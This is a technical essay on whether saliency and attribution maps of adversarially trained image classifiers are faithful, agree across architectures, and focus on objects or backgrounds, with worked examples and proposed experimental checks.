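A PGD-trained ResNet and a noise-trained GoogLeNet share neither an architecture nor a training method, so comparing their maps would be a harder test than any comparison that Santos and colleagues report. If the maps agreed much better than those of two standard networks, robustness itself would be the likely cause. If they didn't, the agreement among PGD-trained networks would probably be due more to their shared training method than to robustness.

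## What agreement between maps would mean for explanation methods

If robust networks with different architectures produce similar attribution maps, that agreement alone does not show that the maps are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the networks rely on. It also does not show that the maps highlight the object and not its background, that one network's map can explain another network, or that the attribution methods with the highest agreement are the best. Other experiments suggest that the input gradients of robust networks are fairly faithful, but the evidence about backgrounds conflicts.

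### Do the highlighted pixels matter?

An obvious way to test a map is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the network still recognises the image. But a network trained on whole photographs may fail on one full of black holes only because it has never seen such an image. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, avoided this problem by training new networks on the altered images:

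1. Train a network, and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's score.
2. Make one copy of the data set that keeps only the top *k* per cent of each image's pixels, and another that keeps only the bottom *k* per cent. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
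4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

The difference is positive if large gradients mark the more informative pixels, and it averages zero for a random ranking.

For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever the copies kept less than 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for recognising the image than those with the largest. For robust ResNets, the difference was positive and grew with the ε used in training. On SVHN, simple networks without convolutions had positive differences even after standard training, but the robust ones did better by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points when the copies kept 10% of the pixels.

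This is good evidence that robust networks' gradients point to informative pixels, but not necessarily to the pixels the original network used, because a new network could learn from something the original ignored. The shape of the mask might also help the new network. If the remaining pixels trace the outline of a horse, the network can recognise the horse from the outline, whatever the pixel values are. Robust networks' gradients tend to follow visible outlines, so this could favour them.

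Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such a test can't be conclusive unless we know which features a network uses, so they built BlockMNIST, a data set for which we know them. Each image stacks two blocks, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other with a fixed pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and almost none of their predictions changed when the researchers set the pattern's pixels to zero. The gradients of standard networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

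When the digit was always at the top, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit too. Shah and colleagues concluded that a standard network's gradient also marks places where the evidence appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage.

In a simpler version of the data set, saliency maps can agree without being faithful. Each example consists of ten numbers, all zero except one of the first five, which is +1 or −1 and determines the label. A standard network with one hidden layer classified every test example correctly, but its gradient gave equal weight to all five possible positions. Two such networks would have almost identical saliency maps, and neither map would show which number determined the answer. The gradient of an adversarially trained network identified the right position.

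The standard networks' gradients are accurate in the sense that adding a little of the signal at one of the other positions would change the score. But someone who reads a saliency map usually wants to know what produced this particular answer.

Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness without retraining, using a score called ROAD that is higher when accuracy falls quickly as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. For integrated gradients, adversarial training raised the score from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 but made almost no difference on Fashion-MNIST (0.32 before and 0.31 after). Comparing scores between networks is also risky, because a network that is very sensitive to missing pixels will lose accuracy quickly whichever pixels are removed first.

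### The part of a class score that doesn't affect the prediction

A more basic problem concerns the class scores from which most saliency maps come. A network converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out what this means for gradients. Add the same function *q*(*x*) to the score *S*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) of every class, and the probabilities stay the same:

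$$\frac{e^{S_k(x)+q(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)+q(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}$$

However, the gradient of each score changes from ∇*S*<sub>k</sub> to ∇*S*<sub>k</sub> + ∇*q*. Since *q* can be any smooth function, it could depend only on the top left corner of the image. Every saliency map would then highlight that corner, although *q* doesn't affect any prediction.

Two networks that give identical probabilities for every image can therefore have unrelated saliency maps, and two networks that classify quite differently can have similar ones if the same large *q* dominates both. Training might produce such a function even though nobody adds one on purpose. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a trained network's score for a class partly reflects how typical the image is of that class. Photographs of dogs and trucks have a lot in common because they are photographs, and the part of the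 score that reflects these shared features would act like *q*. If robust training strengthened this part, saliency maps might agree because the networks had learned similar things about photographs in general, not because they distinguished dogs from trucks in similar ways.

Researchers can remove *q* by taking the gradient of the logarithm of the class's probability, or of the usual loss. If Santos and colleagues used scores from before the softmax, their correlations would be worth recomputing with log-probabilities. A sharp drop in the agreement between robust networks would mean that much of it had come from the part that doesn't affect predictions.

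Srinivas and Fleuret show that a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss, like the sine wave in the earlier CKA example, can greatly change the loss's gradients too. PGD training doesn't strictly rule out such a ripple, because one of height 0.001 can raise the worst loss within ε by at most 0.001.

### Object and background

Santos and colleagues also asked whether adversarial training makes a network's maps focus on the object. They chose 1,200 STL-10 images, 40 from each of the ten classes at each of three levels of model confidence (below 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.9, and at least 0.9), and marked the object in every image by hand. They calculated what they call the signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the average attribution of the object's pixels by that of the background's pixels, and reported it in decibels, a logarithmic scale.

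Under every attribution method except guided backpropagation, the ratio was higher for PGD-trained networks than for Adam-trained ones, and among the PGD-trained networks it rose with confidence. That rise was statistically significant only for saliency, integrated gradients and input × gradient. The exception makes sense if guided backpropagation mostly traces edges, because backgrounds contain edges too.

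The ratio can rise without the network relying more on the object. Suppose a network's broad pattern of sensitivity averages 4 on the object and 1 on the background, and fine detail adds 3 to both averages. The ratio is then 7/4, or 1.75. Removing the fine detail raises it to 4 without changing the broad pattern. The four images that Santos and colleagues plotted in detail would fit this account, since PGD training mainly lowered the attribution of their background pixels.

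The ratio compares averages, so it doesn't measure a region's total influence. If an object fills a fifth of the picture and its pixels average three times the attribution of background pixels, the ratio is 3. But the background still has the larger total (0.8 × 1 = 0.8, against 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the object).

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, measured reliance on the background without using attribution maps and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They introduced RIVAL-10, one of the three data sets in Santos and colleagues' study, which comes with an outline of the object in each image. They added random noise to the object alone or to the background alone and recorded how often each network was still correct. With *a*<sub>bg</sub> for the accuracy under background noise, *a*<sub>fg</sub> for the accuracy under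 noise on the object, and *ā* for the average of the two, they defined relative foreground sensitivity as

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The score is the gap between a network's two accuracies divided by the largest gap possible at their average. A network with accuracies of 80% and 60% scores 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. One with 90% and 80% scores 0.1/0.3, which is also 0.33, because its largest possible gap is smaller. The score is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise elsewhere does.

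Robust ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of any group of networks, much lower than standard ResNets. The ε used in training made little difference. When the background was replaced with plain grey in another test, robust ResNets were among the networks whose accuracy fell most.

Santos and colleagues reply that the experimental conditions were quite different, and that Moayeri and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates for their main comparison and seem to have tested fewer settings for robust ResNets than for other networks. The lack of uncertainty estimates is a reasonable complaint, but random variation in which images were chosen is unlikely to explain the result. With about 5,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 0.7 percentage points, and Moayeri and colleagues repeated each test with ten samples of noise at each of seven noise levels.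 Variation between training runs is a more serious source of uncertainty, and it affects both studies.

I think both results are probably right about what they measured. A gradient describes a network's response to tiny changes, while the other study used very strong noise. Even the weakest noise had a standard deviation of 30 brightness levels out of 255. Spread over half of a 224 by 224 image, it has an L2 length of about 32 before clipping, more than ten times the largest limit Klabunde and colleagues considered for robust ImageNet networks. A network could be insensitive to tiny changes in the grass around a dog and still fail when strong noise covers the grass.

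The networks were also trained differently. Moayeri and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, froze them and fitted a new final layer for the ten classes. Their robust networks had been adversarially trained with an L2 limit. Santos and colleagues trained directly on STL-10 and probably used an L-infinity limit.

Differences in how networks use shape might help explain the conflict. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, distorted the textures and shapes in images. According to Santos and colleagues' summary, adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to changes in texture and seemed to depend more on shapes and contours. An object's outline borders the background, so strong noise on either side can hide it. If robust networks rely on outlines, background noise would greatly reduce their accuracy even if they don't use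 the grass or water itself. Their gradients might still be largest just inside the outline, where the pixels count as part of the object.

This explanation is speculative, but researchers could easily test it by repeating the noise experiment while leaving a narrow band on both sides of the outline untouched. If the robust networks' unusual sensitivity to the background disappeared, the outline was probably the cause. If it remained, the networks would probably be using the background itself.

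Networks use at least some backgrounds as evidence. Moayeri and colleagues sorted images by how poorly Grad-CAM maps matched the object, and found networks using water and coasts to recognise ships, and twigs and branches to recognise birds. Ships and birds had low relative foreground sensitivity across several kinds of network. We should expect this when networks learn from the same photographs, since water is a useful clue for any architecture. Two robust networks' maps of a ship could agree closely because both networks use the same shortcut.

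### Using one network's map to explain another

Sharing maps between networks would let a company keep an accurate standard network for its predictions and use a robust network to produce clean maps. Srinivas and Fleuret provide some evidence for this idea. They trained four versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, including a standard one, one with a penalty on the size of the input gradient, and one trained by score matching, which brings the gradients of the class scores closer to the directions that make an image more typical of its class. They used each version's gradients to choose the least important pixels of an image, replaced those pixels with the image's average colour, and tested the standard network on the altered images.

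The standard network kept more accuracy when the pixels were chosen using gradients from the penalised network or the score-matched network than when they were chosen using its own, so a network's own map is not always the best guide to that network. Neither of the other two networks had adversarial training, but a gradient penalty also makes networks more robust, so maps from adversarially trained networks might do equally well.

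However, the test only required a map to identify pixels that the standard network didn't need. Any map that marks the object and leaves out plain background will do fairly well, because most reasonable classifiers need the object more than a patch of sky. A standard network's own gradients are too noisy to show even this reliably. So a borrowed map may be a good guess about what classifiers generally use.

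A robust network's map is of little help when someone suspects that a particular standard network has a fault. Suppose a standard network has learned that photographs of horses often carry a photographer's watermark, while a robust network has not. The robust network's map would highlight the horse, and someone using it to explain the standard network would wrongly conclude that the standard network uses the horse too. The maps of robust and standard networks correlated only weakly in Santos and colleagues' experiments, and the gradients that Wang and colleagues compared were almost unrelated. If a company uses a standard network to make decisions, it should get its explanations from that network, even if the maps look worse.

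Similar maps don't justify borrowing explanations between two robust networks either, because a saliency map doesn't always show which answer the evidence supported. For example, suppose a network separates dogs from wolves with the scores *f*(*x*) for "dog" and −*f*(*x*) for "wolf". Swapping the two scores makes a second network that gives the opposite answer for every image. But the two networks have identical saliency maps, because the gradients of *f* and −*f* differ only in sign, which a saliency map discards.

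Real robust networks disagree far less than this, but they sometimes predict different classes, and a shared map can't explain why. If both maps highlight an animal's muzzle but one network predicts "dog" and the other "wolf", the cause could be how each network uses the muzzle. A signed map of the score difference *S*<sub>dog</sub> − *S*<sub>wolf</sub> for each network would be more useful, because it would show where brightening a pixel moves that network towards "dog", and the common function *q* would cancel out.

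### Ranking attribution methods

Santos and colleagues asked which attribution methods to trust as well as how training affects maps. Only saliency, integrated gradients and input × gradient gave signal-to-noise ratios that rose significantly with the confidence of PGD-trained networks. They conclude from this that these three methods capture what a network finds important and that Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation do not.

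This assumes that a robust network relies more on the object when it is more confident. But a network could be very confident that an image shows a ship because of the water. A faithful method should then highlight the water, but doing so would lower its rank. To test a method fairly, researchers need to know what the network uses, as they do with BlockMNIST.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) found almost the opposite ranking in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*. They tested nine attribution methods on standard and PGD-trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2, and on two ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Grad-CAM and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the network's response, performed best overall. They recommend Grad-CAM for an arbitrary convolutional network.

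They used four measures:

- The pointing game checks whether the highest-ranked pixel lies inside a box that people drew around the object.
- Weakly supervised localisation turns the map into a box and checks whether it overlaps the human box by more than half, dividing the area in both boxes by the area in at least one.
- Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels step by step and averages the probability of the class along the way. A lower result is better.
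- Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels step by step. A higher result is better.

Robust networks had better maps on some measures but not on others. The table shows which version of the networks did better on each measure, across 2,000 ImageNet pictures that both versions classified correctly.

| Measure | Gradient-based methods | CAM and Grad-CAM | Methods that hide or blur parts of the image |
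|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Robust | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Localisation | Robust | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Deletion | Robust | Robust | Robust |
| Insertion | Standard | Standard | Standard |

Deletion and Insertion give opposite results largely because robust networks are less confident. The standard ResNet-50 gave an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one 0.56. Suppose both probabilities fall linearly to zero as the first half of the pixels is removed. The average over the full removal is a quarter of the starting value, or 0.22 for the standard network and 0.14 for the robust one. Lower scores are better on Deletion, so the robust network scores better even though the two maps are equally good. Higher scores are better on Insertion, so that metric favors the standard network. Across networks, Nourelahi and colleagues found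 a rank correlation of 0.88 between average confidence and average Deletion score. Dividing each curve by the network's probability for the complete image would remove the simplest form of this bias.

The two localisation measures don't have this problem, but they rest on the assumption that a network should use the object. They also favour maps that highlight a compact region, since a coarse blob like Grad-CAM's is easier to turn into a box than scattered bright pixels. On average, Grad-CAM passed the localisation test on 62% of images, compared with 47% for plain gradients and 45% for integrated gradients. Nourelahi and colleagues note that even a Gaussian blob, which uses no information about the network, localises about 52% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, so they excluded images in which the object's box covered more than half of the picture.

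Agreement between networks is a bad way to rank explanation methods, because high agreement can come from a method that ignores the network as well as from networks that work alike. A method that returned a bright spot in the centre of every picture would produce maps with a correlation of 1 between any two networks, robust or not. An edge detector would too, and its maps would look much more convincing.

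A more useful comparison would include pairs of networks known to differ. Researchers could train one network to name the digit in the two-item pictures described earlier and another to name the shape, then train a second copy of each with a different seed. A good method should produce similar maps for the copies and different maps for the networks with different tasks. Its score could be the correlation between copies minus the correlation across tasks, which would be zero for the central blob and the edge detector.

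### Agreement as a check on stability

Agreement is more useful for checking whether an explanation depends on accidents. Most work on the stability of maps asks whether a small change to the image changes the map of one network. Bhusal and colleagues analyse this for a one-layer model *f*(*x*) = *H*(*w*·*x*), where *H* is a smooth function and *w* holds the weights. The gradient is *H*′(*w*·*x*)*w*, and when the image changes from *x* to *x*′, the gradient changes by at most

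$$\lVert \nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert \;\le\; \max|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

The second derivative *H*″ measures how sharply *H* curves. Maps are therefore stable if *H* is nearly straight and the weights are small. Real networks have many layers, but the result suggests that training can make maps more stable without changing the attribution method.

In experiments by Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training made maps sparser and less sensitive to noise in the image, but worsened relative output stability, a measure that compares the change in a map with the change in the network's class scores. On Fashion-MNIST, this measure rose from 11.03 to 13.12 for plain gradients (lower is better), while on CIFAR-10 it rose only from 2.33 to 2.55. They see this as a drawback of adversarial training, since a map can change noticeably while the class scores stay almost the same.

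The drawback may be smaller than it seems. Suppose noise changes a standard network's map by 10% and its scores by 5%, a ratio of 2. If the same noise changes a robust network's map by 6% and its scores by 2%, the ratio is 3, although the robust network's map is more stable. Adversarial training is designed to keep a network's output steady, so it can easily raise the ratio this way. The results on ImageNette, another ten-class subset of ImageNet, are weak evidence about robust networks, because the adversarially trained network there classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly.

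Bhusal and colleagues then added a block to the network that blurs its early activations during adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, this reduced the score from 13.12 to 11.77. They also showed maps from the different networks to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the classification based on the map. Average trust was 2.02 for standard networks, 3.08 after adversarial training, and 3.14 after adversarial training with the blurring block. The study did not test whether the maps helped the students spot a network's mistakes, and a sharp map of the wrong evidence might also have earned a high rating.

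Comparing networks extends the idea of stability from the image to the training process. A team that plans to use a robust classifier could check an explanation as follows:

1. Train several robust networks on the same data with different random seeds, and include at least two clearly different architectures.
2. Pick an image for which all the networks predict the same class, and compute a map from each with the same attribution method. Use the gradient of the log-probability of that class so that irrelevant parts of the scores cancel out.
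3. Measure how much the most important pixels overlap, as well as the correlation over the whole map.
4. Compare the result with the agreement between maps of unrelated images, the control for shared biases described earlier.

Two unrelated maps would score only about 0.026 on Re Depaolini and Hasson's measure of overlap between the top 5% of pixels. Even the lowest score they found within one architecture, 0.41, is far above chance.

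The check works best as a warning. If a robust ResNet's map of a retina highlights one blood vessel and the maps from nine other networks highlight a different area, a doctor shouldn't conclude that the vessel is why such photographs indicate disease. The ResNet's map may still be faithful, because that network may use the vessel. The disagreement only shows that other networks can reach the same answer without it, or that some of the maps are wrong. Similarly, the "selective ensembles" described earlier give no prediction when their members disagree about an input.

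If all the networks agree, the team can rule out a random seed or a quirk of one architecture as the reason for the highlighted area, but not a shortcut in the training data. For example, ten robust networks might all highlight the water around a ship. The team could test for this by pasting the ship onto a car park and seeing whether the networks still recognise it.
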